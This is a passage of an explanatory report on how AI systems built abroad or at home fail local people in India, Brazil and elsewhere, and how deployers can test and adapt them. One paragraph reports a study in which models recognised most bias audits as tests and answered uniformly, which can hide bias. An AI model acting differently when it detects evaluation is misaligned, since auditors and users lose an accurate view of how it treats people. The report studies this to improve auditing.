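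If the retrained model confused those two labourers and a model trained on a broad sample of Indians would not have, the error would be a transfer failure, even though the makers had used Indian photographs. Retraining on local data does not prevent such failures if the data are poor. No published error rates show whether the model failed in this way, or whether retraining on photographs of film stars improved the original model, so transfer can be neither confirmed nor ruled out as a cause.

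Delhi's police told the Delhi High Court in 2018 that the facial recognition system they used to look for missing children had an accuracy of 2%, and by 2019 the figure was 1%. An accuracy of 2% could mean that 98 of every 100 matches were wrong, or that the system found only two of every 100 missing children, perhaps because the others were not in the photographs it searched. Children's faces also change as they grow, which would make matching harder for a model trained in India too.

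In September 2026, OECD's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026) reported that the system had placed at least 25 people at protests in the city while police, prison and court records showed they were in jail. The errors alone don't establish their cause. The model may have been poor at distinguishing Indian faces, the pictures may have been blurred, or the database may have been so large that it contained many lookalikes. Whoever built the model, the police could have caught these errors by checking the matches against prison records.

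The vendor's nationality is also an unreliable indicator of whether transfer caused a failure. Police identified the accused in a Delhi murder case with image enhancement tools and face recognition software from Innefu Labs, an Indian company, according to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. Some of the suspects have spent years in jail without trial. If the software misidentified any of them, transfer could still be the cause, because an Indian company can build on a foreign model, as the makers of the film-star service did.

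Software from the Spanish company Herta runs on cameras in railway stations across eastern India. In *Made in Spain*, Schmidt, Aggarwal and Carrascón (2026) quote a former Herta researcher who said that data from the company's early Indian deployments were central to fixing the algorithm's poor performance on non-white faces. This suggests that earlier versions had a transfer failure that local data reduced. Herta replied that it does not use customers' operational data to train its algorithms by default. Neither statement includes error rates for Indian passengers.

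Even an excellent model would produce false alerts in a railway system this large. One of Herta's partners said that a single camera at the busiest station sees 10,000 people in five minutes. If ten of them were falsely matched, the police would receive a false alert every 30 seconds. Passengers have no way to contest a false match. Delhi's police said in 2022 that they treated a similarity of 80% as a positive identification. The deployer chooses this threshold, and a higher one would produce fewer false alerts but miss more wanted people.

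Four legal scholars told Schmidt and colleagues that the railway system and one in Ahmedabad would be unlawful in the EU, which has largely banned live face recognition by police in public places since 2025. That is a serious objection to exporting the software, but it doesn't make the surveillance a transfer failure, because an Indian-built system used on the same crowds would be just as intrusive.

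Tech Policy Press reports that police in Tamil Nadu use an app that an Indian government research body built on top of the national police records. This app may be a suitable comparison for Herta's software. Testing both on the same photographs of ordinary Indians would help show whether transfer caused the failures. However, the police records are not good local data either. According to figures that Sambasivan and colleagues cite, Dalits and Adivasis made up 34% of prisoners awaiting trial in 2015 but 25% of the population. A face database drawn from such records would carry that imbalance into every search.

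### Wrongful stops in Brazil

In July 2019, police in Rio de Janeiro took a woman to a police station after cameras in Copacabana matched her face to that of a woman wanted for murder. The wanted woman was already in prison. The telecoms company Oi had supplied the system, which used technology from the Chinese company Huawei.

The software had matched the wrong face, and the police were searching for someone they had already caught. A model trained on good Brazilian data might have avoided the false match, but an up-to-date list of wanted people would have prevented the stop even with the foreign model. Determining whether the false match was a transfer failure would require running the same images through a comparable Brazilian system, and nobody has published such a test.

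Galdon Clavell and Magaard mention another woman in Brazil who was misidentified during Carnival and falsely accused. Counting such cases would not establish the cause either. Even if most of the people wrongly stopped were *preta* or *parda*, an auditor would still need to know how many people of each colour the cameras had scanned and who was on the wanted list. A list of mostly Black suspects could produce more false matches for Black passers-by even if the model distinguished all faces equally well.

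In neighbouring Argentina, the main problem with a face recognition system in Buenos Aires was how officials used it. The law restricted the system to a list of fugitives, but court-ordered examinations found that it had run queries on more than 15,000 other people. A better model would have made these searches more effective. A court declared the system unconstitutional.

### Salta's pregnancy predictor and Uruguay's crime software

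The government of Salta, a province in northern Argentina, worked with Microsoft on a system to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. In 2018 the governor said on television that it could be used to identify them by name five or six years in advance. The system's data came from families in Salta itself, although Microsoft's involvement makes it look like a US company's model imposed on poor Argentine families.

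Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed the method from its published description. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount that the researchers found bias in the database and contamination in the training data, meaning that records used to train the model, or copies of them, were also in the data used to test it. Suppose a model is right about 70% of girls who weren't in its training data, but 30 of the 100 test records are copied from that data. If the model has memorised the answers for those 30 and gets 49 of the other 70 right, its measured accuracy is 79%. Such contamination would inflate the result in any country.

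The Salta system's faults were therefore not caused by transfer, since a local company building the same model on the same records would have produced them too. Transfer became possible in 2019, when Brazil's Ministry of Citizenship announced an agreement with Microsoft to try similar technology, reportedly starting in the north-eastern city of Campina Grande. Without published results for Brazilian girls, nobody can tell whether the technology failed there, but an inflated accuracy figure from Salta would have been no reason to expect it to work.

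Uruguay is a rarer case because the foreign product had a local alternative. In 2013 the country's Interior Ministry bought PredPol, US software that predicts where crimes will occur from the type, place and time of past ones. The ministry later dropped it, reportedly after finding that its own analysts' crime maps worked at least as well.

That made PredPol a poor purchase, but it is weak evidence of a transfer failure. PredPol and the locally made maps both relied on Montevideo's own crime records, so the maps shared PredPol's main weakness. When officers patrol a district more heavily, they record more crime there, which seems to justify more patrols. Any resident harmed by the resulting excessive policing could have been harmed the same way under the local maps, so on what is known, transfer did not cause that harm.

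### Two models trained at home

Two Latin American systems help show how much harm a model can still do in the country that supplied its data. Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, which audited both. The first is a child-welfare model in a country they do not name. It used 280 variables from seven official sources to score 3.9 million children, and each month it helped local offices decide which children to look at first.

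The model's developers reported a c-statistic of 0.94, which indicates excellent ranking but not 94% accuracy. At the threshold that triggered an alert, the model flagged 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

The alerts also included many children who were not separated. About three in every 1,000 children were separated, and the system flagged the 5% with the highest scores. Among a million children, that means 3,000 separations and 50,000 alerts. If the model catches 73% of the 3,000, 2,190 alerts are correct, or about 4%. Alerts could still be useful if they only prompt an offer of help, but it would be dangerous for a caseworker to treat an alert as proof of neglect, or the lack of one as proof of safety.

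The developers had considered five outcomes and chose separation from the family because it was the easiest to predict. Many children suffer serious harm without ever being separated, sometimes because the agency never hears of them. The model therefore tended to rate children as high risk if they resembled the agency's past cases. It predicted high risk for citizens 1.62 times as often as for foreign children, although migrant children were plausibly in more danger. Many migrant children lacked a national identity number and so were probably missing from the records.

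Every month, the system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents, although the developers had left both groups out when they trained and tested the model. For these children, the gap between the training data and the real population was as much a distribution shift as any caused by using a model in another country.

The second system, Robot Laura, warns staff in Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate, using the patient's last five sets of vital signs. The auditors examined 2,874 records from a hospital in southern Brazil. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the warnings about men were right, compared with 39.3% of those about women.

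Part of this difference could come from the base rate, as in the hiring example. If fewer young women than young men die in hospital, warnings about women will be wrong more often. But a lower base rate alone doesn't explain the auditors' other finding, that the system missed young women who were in danger at 1.43 times the rate of the comparison group.

Local data did not prevent such failures in either system, just as they did not prevent the Indian language model Sarvam from failing at salary advice. Good local data might still prevent them, since the child-welfare records left out many of the children most in need. Both systems provide a realistic baseline for judging a foreign model. If a hospital in São Paulo bought a US warning system that was right for 40% of the young women it flagged, that figure would be no worse than that of a system made in Brazil, although it would look alarming.

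### Chatbots that assume another country

People who ask a chatbot for advice often don't mention where they live. Suppose the woman in São Paulo whose bank refused her a loan asks, in English, what she can do. If the chatbot assumes she is in the United States, it may tell her to look for the lender's notice giving its main reasons, which would be correct advice for someone in Chicago. It may not mention that Brazilian law lets her request the bank's criteria and a review, so she could miss the chance to use that right.

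The English judiciary's guidance on AI warns judges that chatbots' answers about the law are often based heavily on US law. It lists American spelling and references to overseas cases as signs that someone may have used a chatbot to prepare a document. The guidance gives no error rate, and it predates the newest models, which may be better at working out where a user is.

An auditor can find the cause by asking the same question twice, first without naming a country and then naming Brazil. If naming Brazil corrects the answer, the model can apply Brazilian law but defaulted to another country's. If the answer stays wrong, the model probably lacks enough information about Brazilian law. Both can be transfer failures, because a comparable chatbot built for Brazilians would apply Brazilian law correctly by default. If a good Brazilian chatbot also got the answer wrong, perhaps because the courts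 disagree, the cause would be the difficulty of the law rather than transfer.

Manners are a clearer test than law. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr et al., 2025) tested language models on *taarof*, an Iranian form of politeness in which people often refuse an offer before accepting it. If a taxi driver waves away the fare, for example, the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. In situations that called for *taarof*, the models behaved appropriately about 34–42% of the time, compared with 82% for native speakers. One of the models was a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted to Persian, so training on the local language had not been enough.

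Asking in Persian instead of English raised DeepSeek V3's score from about 37% to 69%, so the model evidently had much more information about *taarof* than it used when answering in English. Training Llama 3 on examples of good and bad *taarof* raised its score from about 37% to 80%, close to that of native speakers. This meets the test for a transfer failure better than any of the police cases, because training the same model on good local data removed most of its error on the same task. However, the errors in the experiment were only breaches of etiquette.

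A chatbot can also change how people express themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short texts about subjects such as food and festivals, some with an AI model suggesting how to continue. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. When Indians wrote about their favourite food or festival, the model tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. A model built on good Indian data would probably have suggested something else, but the experiment did not include one. Such a model might also have pushed everyone towards the food and festivals of the Hindu majority, as GPT-4 Turbo did in its stories about Indian families.

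## Local evaluation: testing a foreign model where it will be used

A local evaluation tests the unchanged model on the target country's people, cases and rules, ideally before the model affects anyone. The cause of many failures in India and Brazil remains unknown because nobody published one.

### What doesn't count

Providers sometimes test a model for a new market by translating a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. If a US provider translates its questions on employment law into Hindi, they are still about US law. The results show whether the model can read Hindi, but not whether it can explain who may apply for a post reserved under Indian law.

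A compliance review examines documents rather than a model's outputs. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, certifies an organisation's processes and paperwork, not the behaviour of its AI systems. A provider could therefore hold the certificate without having scored a single Indian applicant.

External validation comes closer to a local test because it uses people from outside the model's training data, but researchers often choose whichever dataset is easiest to get. The US health records company Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reported a c-statistic of 0.73 to 0.83 from three healthcare systems. Later studies found 0.60 to 0.64 (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, *All models are local*, 2023). Epic then announced that it would fit the next version to each site's patients.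 Youssef and colleagues add that if a model for predicting hospital readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how, given how much patients, care and record-keeping differ.

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), Raman, Shen and colleagues argue that deployers are best placed to run local tests, because the provider of a general-purpose model can't foresee all its uses. They propose that providers study how design choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply. This division of responsibilities suits a large bank better than a São Paulo firm with twenty staff, which would need help from the provider or an industry body.

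### The steps

Suppose a state-owned bank in Mumbai wants to test the US hiring score before using it.

1. Choose the decision and the harm. The bank plans to reject everyone below 60, so the main harm is that a capable applicant loses an interview. The test should cover the whole process. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, warns that software may lose information from some document styles or languages when it reads a CV, before any scoring takes place.
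2. Name the groups with local experts. They can advise on how finely to divide castes and on which details give a group away.
3. Collect cases. The bank needs applicants like those it will actually score, along with their groups and, where possible, how they later performed.
4. Test accuracy and calibration in each group. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of the applicants to whom it gives a 30% chance of doing well, about 30% should do well.
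5. Run counterfactual audits for each group.
6. Check the legal rule. For this bank, that includes checking whether the threshold leaves enough candidates to fill the reserved posts.
7. Set a stopping condition before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit them.
8. Repeat the test at fixed intervals, and whenever the model, the job or the applicants change.

Outcomes are the hardest information to collect. Youssef and colleagues recommend a trial in "silent mode", in which the software records its predictions but staff don't act on them. A hospital can then compare the predictions with what happened to every patient. A bank that hired without looking at the scores would learn how its low-scoring recruits performed, but it still wouldn't know how the people it turned down would have done.

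Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, avoided this problem by inventing the applicants. They used 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market and wrote 15 versions of a CV for each, removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. Fifteen specialists checked which versions were stronger, with an average agreement of 81%. Four language models then assessed all 210 CVs. When three required qualifications were missing and the models had to fill in a checklist, the detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A bank could run such a test without hiring anyone, but it wouldn't show whether those qualifications lead to good work.

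### How many people a test needs

Suppose the bank expects a sensitivity of 80% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

In this formula, p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error and n is the number of people needed, so n is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05², or about 246. Sensitivity is measured only among people who would do well, so the bank needs 246 of them in each group. If 5% of applicants would do well, the bank has to follow about 4,920 applicants per group (246 ÷ 0.05).

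| Margin of error | Suitable people needed per group | Applicants per group if 20% are suitable | Applicants per group if 5% are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 310 | 1,240 |
| 5 points | 246 | 1,230 | 4,920 |
| 3 points | 683 | 3,415 | 13,660 |

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome category. A sensitivity estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 cases and 5.5 with 200.

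Comparing two groups takes more people, because both figures are uncertain. With 246 suitable applicants in each group, the margin on the difference is about 7 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 492 suitable applicants in each group, which means 9,840 applicants per group if 5% of applicants are suitable.

A bank is unlikely to get these numbers of applicants from most small groups. If Adivasis applied in proportion to their 8% share of India's population, the bank would need about 61,500 applicants to include 4,920 Adivasis. More realistically, a bank might have 200 Dalit applicants, ten of whom would do well. If the score picked out eight of the ten, the measured sensitivity would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 94%. The bank couldn't tell whether the score misses half of all suitable Dalit applicants or almost none.

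Suppose the bank's stopping condition is that it won't use the score if sensitivity in any group could be below 70%. A result of 74% from 246 suitable people has a range of roughly 68.5% to 79.5%, so the score fails. It also fails for the ten Dalit applicants, even though its measured sensitivity for them is higher, because ten people are too few to rule out a value below 70%. A weaker rule that stopped only for a statistically significant gap would allow the score to be used for small groups almost regardless of how it treated them.

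The bank can collect extra test cases from small groups, combine several castes into one group, or pool results with other employers that use the same score for similar jobs. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes this kind of pooling for language models, with each auditor sharing summary statistics from its own small set of queries. According to the paper, a query set that doesn't represent the population the model serves can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is.

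Selection rates are easier to measure than sensitivity because every applicant counts toward them, whatever their later performance. Measuring a selection rate of 24% to within 5 points takes about 281 applicants per group. That is enough for a rough check of how many applicants the model selects from each group, but it doesn't show whether those selected are the ones who would perform well.

### Counterfactual audits can mislead

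A counterfactual audit avoids the shortage of people, since the auditor can invent as many applicants as needed. Roy and colleagues used one to test for caste bias. They made 80 versions of each CV, identical except for the surname, which was either associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes or from outside those groups. They found no statistically significant link between the type of surname and either the score or the chance of being shortlisted.

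This is more relevant to a recruiter than the word-association tests that found strong caste stereotypes, because the models were judging qualifications. However, it covers only four models, and any misclassified surnames would have made a real gap look smaller. Scores also differed sharply within some pairs. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened IT CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, which the researchers classed as SC/ST, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. In other pairs, the SC/ST name scored higher. The researchers picked these examples afterwards from thousands of scores, so they are better evidence of erratic scoring than of caste bias.

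The format of the question can create a disparity by itself. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine language models pairs of Australian CVs that differed only in a passage about community activities and interests, which either hinted at the applicant's background or was left out. When the models had to choose a winner, they mostly picked whichever CV came first, and the results implied a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 against applicants from minority backgrounds, less than half the four-fifths threshold. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs equal and the disparity disappeared.

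In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, varying names associated with race and gender in the US. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the difference could be due to chance.

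They also found that an audit may fail to measure bias if it is obviously a test. The models always ranked four candidates equal when their applications differed only in names that suggested different races, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When later asked what such requests were for, the models described 89% of them as fairness or bias tests. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on sets of candidates with different qualifications, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality.

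The researchers tested whether their audit could detect bias by deliberately adding some to the rankings. When they shifted the rankings against one group by 0.50 positions, the audit measured a shift of 0.48. It couldn't reliably detect added gaps of 0.10 or less, so it could have missed a small real bias.

An auditor in Mumbai could copy these precautions by allowing ties, asking the question in several formats, including pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and planting a known bias. Each pair should also appear in both orders, because the direction of the order effect varies. The models that Roy and colleagues tested favoured the CV that came second.

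The auditor would still have to choose the right details to vary. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes software that rescores each real applicant after replacing any details that signal a protected group. In a test on US census data that used income in place of a hiring decision, reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores changed most identified 55% of the people those details had harmed. But the software checks only the details on its list, so with a US list it would miss surnames that signal caste.

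### Why one test isn't enough

A provider can replace a model without changing the product's name, and the new version may be biased in the opposite direction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to call back fictitious applicants for US jobs. The two applicants in each of the 24,024 pairs differed only in whether their name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either had no significant gap, as with GPT-5.4-mini, or favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

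GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, so the evidence for the earlier half of this pattern comes from a single product. It still shows that an audit of one version can't be relied on for the next. The names were American, and nobody has published a comparable history for caste.

An unchanged model can also go out of date. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, while actual deaths had fallen to 2.8%. Its c-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the growing overestimate of deaths.

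Thresholds also need rechecking. Barach reports that a threshold for flagging biased decisions "transferred poorly" from one set of data to another, but gives no figures. Roy and colleagues provide firmer evidence. They found the cut-off score that best matched each language model's own yes-or-no shortlisting decisions, and it ranged from 53 to 73 across models. An employer that switched models but kept a threshold of 60 could become much stricter or more lenient without intending to.

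Youssef and colleagues therefore propose "recurring local validation", which means testing the model at each site before it goes into use and regularly for as long as it is used there. They suggest that external validation may not be necessary. Van Calster and colleagues agree on local testing and monitoring, but they would find good recent results from dozens of varied locations reassuring, though not a guarantee. Van Calster and colleagues' position is more useful to small deployers. A bank with ten suitable Dalit applicants can't establish much alone, and it would learn more from other Indian banks' results than from another year of its own data.

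Repeated tests can also be hard to interpret once people act on a model's predictions. If a hospital responds to a warning and saves the patient, the records show a predicted death that didn't happen. A successful model could then appear to overestimate risk.

### Two tests made for India

IndQA, a benchmark OpenAI released in November 2025, avoids the main weakness of translated tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 Indian experts wrote its 2,278 questions directly in 12 languages, including Hinglish. The questions cover ten subjects, among them food, history, religion, and law and ethics. For each question, the experts listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. Another model checks which items an answer satisfies, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

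OpenAI kept only the experts' questions that most of its strongest models had failed, so a score of 40% wouldn't mean that a model gets 60% of ordinary questions about India wrong. OpenAI also cautions that this filtering may put its models at a disadvantage against competitors' models and that scores in different languages aren't comparable.

IndQA measures a model's knowledge, not its decisions about people. A chatbot could explain the history of caste accurately and still suggest different salaries to a Dalit and a Brahmin with the same degree, as models did in *RupeeBias*. A recruiter would need to test both the model's knowledge and its decisions.

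The Indian government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has a standard aimed more directly at such decisions, TEC 57050:2023. Agarwal and Nene (2025) describe it in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*. The developer starts with a questionnaire about the risk of bias from the data, the model and other components. It then sets thresholds for what counts as unfair and tests the system against them, using fairness metrics and trial scenarios. Agarwal works for the Department of Telecommunications, which oversees the centre.

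The standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples in tables. It could therefore apply to a hiring score based on application forms, but not to a chatbot that reads CVs. In 2025, work was under way to extend it to text, images and language models, and to develop a government-funded testing tool called Nishpaksh. Certification schemes were still only proposals, including one for voluntary testing at universities.

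The standard also combines several fairness metrics into one Fairness Score. A single number is convenient for a buyer, but it can hide which group is worse off. If the metrics include demographic parity, the state-owned bank could get a poor score for filling its reserved posts as the law requires.

### The EU's rules on local data

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to consider where a model will be used, which applies to high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Article 10(4), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data to take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to operate, but only "to the extent required by the intended purpose". Article 10(3) also requires the data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system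 will be used, though a provider can achieve this by combining several datasets.

Under Article 42(1), as given on the European Commission's *Article 42* page, regulators presume that a system meets the relevant requirements of Article 10(4) if the provider has both trained and tested it on data reflecting the intended setting. A US provider that trained its score on data from Americans and used data from Germans only for testing wouldn't qualify, though it could still argue that it had taken the German setting into account. The presumption doesn't cover compliance with discrimination law.

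None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 postponed them (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026; Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Cuatrecasas notes that some existing systems also have a grace period.

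The Act protects people in the EU, so a European provider that sells the same score only to employers in Mumbai has no duty under Article 10(4) to test it on Indians. India has no general AI statute that would require such a test. Brazil's LGPD gives companies a reason to test but doesn't prescribe a method.

### Fewer than twenty published audits

Few organisations publish local evaluations where the law doesn't require them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for independent audits and assessments of AI systems used in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia over the past decade. They found fewer than twenty, or roughly ten to fifteen under a stricter definition. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. By contrast, a 2024 British government study counted 524 firms selling AI-checking services in the UK.

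The count covers only published work that the two authors could find. Companies may test their products privately, and ministries may not publish some reports. For example, the authors carried out two audits in Latin America that their clients never released.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding rather than a lack of capacity. They argue that auditors appear wherever someone pays for audits, and that no major funder of AI in these regions requires independent evaluation. Each of their projects there happened because a development bank, aid agency or UN body chose to pay for it. These included 13 brief assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, in which small teams with modest budgets found problems worth fixing in every system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require evaluation, pay for it from the project's budget and commit in advance to publishing the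 results.

The authors disclose that they are auditors and that Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Their profession would benefit from the policy they recommend. Their own evidence suggests that money isn't the only obstacle. In a survey they cite, only 37% of people who described themselves as working in algorithmic auditing had ever taken part in an audit. Amnesty International had the resources to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link people's official records, but it was refused access. In New York City, which has money and a legal requirement, fewer than 5% of the employers covered by the hiring rule published an audit.

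## Local adaptation: thresholds, recalibration and fine-tuning

When the US hiring score performs badly in a Mumbai bank's local test, the bank can still use it if someone can repair it. The table lists the possible repairs, from the smallest change to the model to replacing it entirely.

| Change | What it can repair | What it can't repair | Local data needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
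| New threshold | Too many or too few people selected | People ranked in the wrong order | A few hundred scored cases, with outcomes | Scores only |
| Recalibration | Probabilities that are too high or too low | The wrong order within a group | Cases with outcomes, or sometimes just a local average | Scores only |
| Instructions or local documents | Missing facts, or the wrong country's rules | Learned associations, except unreliably | Correct documents and a set of test questions | Ordinary use of a language model |
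| Local fine-tuning | Learned patterns that don't hold locally | Missing inputs, or prejudice in local records | Hundreds of labelled cases or more | The model's internal values, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| Locally built model | Foreign patterns, inputs and categories | Prejudice or gaps in local records | The most | None |

### Thresholds and recalibration

Suppose four applicants in Mumbai score 72, 64, 57 and 51, and only the one who scored 57 would do well. At the provider's threshold of 60, the bank interviews two people and misses that applicant. It can lower the threshold to 55, but then it interviews three people, because any threshold low enough to include that applicant also includes the two who scored higher.

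Recalibration changes the scores themselves, often with a formula that has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A statistician chooses a and b so that the new scores match what happened to local people. When b is 1, this is the odds correction for a different base rate. Increasing a raises every score, and changing b spreads the scores out or draws them together. As long as b is positive, the four applicants stay in the same order, so the c-statistic, which depends only on that order, doesn't change.

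The bank can change the order of applicants from different groups by fitting a separate formula for each group. If the score is ten points too low for Dalit applicants, adding ten points would move a Dalit applicant on 57 above a general-category applicant on 64. The order among Dalit applicants would stay the same. US law forbids such adjustments by race, so a US provider might not offer this setting.

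Raising or lowering the figures for each group could in principle correct some of the disparities in language models' pay advice, but not all of them. Nair and colleagues checked whether the models ranked the same professional profiles in the same order whatever identity the user stated. Most models did for starting salaries and annual raises, so this adjustment could even out the figures. For counter-offers, many models ranked the profiles differently for different groups, and adjusting the overall level would not fix that.

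A new threshold can be enough when the two places are similar. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, tested this with neural networks that screen emergency patients for COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. They trained each model on patients from one British hospital group, then used it at other groups in three ways: unchanged, with a threshold reset on local patients, and after fine-tuning on local patients. They aimed for a sensitivity of 85%. The table gives averages for each place where they used the models.

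| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, unchanged | 75.7% | 67.2% | 71.0% | 86.2% |
| Sensitivity, new threshold | 80.4% | 79.2% | 88.3% | 86.2% |
| Sensitivity, fine-tuned | 81.4% | 80.1% | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| c-statistic, unchanged or new threshold | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| c-statistic, fine-tuned | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |

The unchanged models ranked patients well, but they missed a third of the infected patients in Portsmouth because the threshold was wrong for that hospital group. Resetting the threshold recovered most of the loss. Fine-tuning also improved the ranking, but only by one or two hundredths.

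Recalibration helped much less with an eye-disease model that moved further. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* describes a model trained on APTOS, a set of Indian retinal photographs, and tested on Messidor-2, a French set. The model caught 92.7% of patients needing referral in the Indian set but only 35.0% in the French one. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but the c-statistic also fell, from 0.984 to 0.795. The model's agreement with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, dropped from 0.873 to 0.455. Recalibrating with local labels raised it to 0.583, recovering less than a third of the drop.

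Some recalibration methods need no local outcome data. *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* presents a model that uses images of tumour tissue to estimate a recurrence score, which patients normally get from a genomic test. To adapt the model to new hospitals, the developers rescaled its output using only an estimate of the average score among local patients, which they could calculate from ordinary clinical details. This is useful where few patients can get the genomic test. However, if the estimated average is wrong for the local population, the rescaling introduces error into every patient's score.

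### Instructions and local documents

The recruiter's chatbot may not produce a score to recalibrate, but the employer can add text to every request, either by writing instructions or by using retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and inserts the relevant passages. If the woman in São Paulo whose bank refused her a loan asks a chatbot for help, retrieval could insert Article 20 of the LGPD, so that the answer doesn't depend on how much Brazilian law the model learned in training. A state-owned bank could insert the reservation rules in the same way.

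A model given the right rule may apply it incorrectly, so the bank would still have to test the chatbot on cases with known answers.

Asking models in general terms to be fair has mixed results. Nair and colleagues repeated their questions about starting salaries with the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" added to the instructions. In English, Sarvam 105B's average salary gap between otherwise identical graduates fell from 46.8% to 34.9%, the largest drop of the nine models. The gaps for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 also narrowed clearly, while those for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were small to begin with, narrowed a little. DeepSeek V3.2's gap barely changed in English and narrowed in Hinglish. GLM 5.1's gap widened in both languages.

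Adding the sentence takes almost no effort, so a deployer might as well try it, provided it measures the gap before and after. A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, though. A model that suggested the same salary to every graduate in India would have no gap, but its advice would be useless. Nair and colleagues have a separate measure of how much the suggested figures respond to better marks or a stronger record at work, but they judged the fairness instruction only by the gap.

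More specific instructions can create new errors. In *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, Zaveri and Shah (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to invent 50 Indian names for each of 128 groups of occupations, then classified the surnames by caste. At most 4% of the names in any broad category of work belonged to Scheduled Castes and at most 1% to Scheduled Tribes, although these groups make up 17.9% and 15.8% of India's workers.

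They then tried two corrections. Naming a district in the request raised the share of Scheduled Caste names to between 10% and 13%, but the models gave nearly the same mix of castes for every district, though the real mix varies greatly. Asking for names from every caste category also made Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe names more common, but mostly in jobs that need little education. An auditor who asked one of these models for a caste-diverse set of invented test applicants could therefore get a set in which the Dalit applicants are cleaners and the Brahmin applicants are engineers.

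Examples worked better than instructions. In another of their experiments, the models had to shortlist three of twelve engineering applicants. Four applicants had Scheduled Caste surnames, four had Scheduled Tribe surnames and four had other surnames. The researchers matched names and CVs at random and repeated this 1,000 times. An unbiased model would give the four applicants with other surnames about 33% of the places. GPT-3.5 gave them 84%, and GPT-4 gave them 64%. When the request included CVs of three people the firm had supposedly hired before, one from each group, these figures fell to 43% and 37%.

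Zaveri and Shah call this "training", but nobody changed the model, so a recruiter could do the same with any chatbot. It is unclear why it worked. The models may have paid more attention to qualifications, or they may have copied the mix of surnames in the examples. If they copied the surnames, using three earlier hires who were all Brahmins might have made the bias worse, and a bank that used its real recent hires as examples could easily make this mistake.

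### A filter based on India's Constitution

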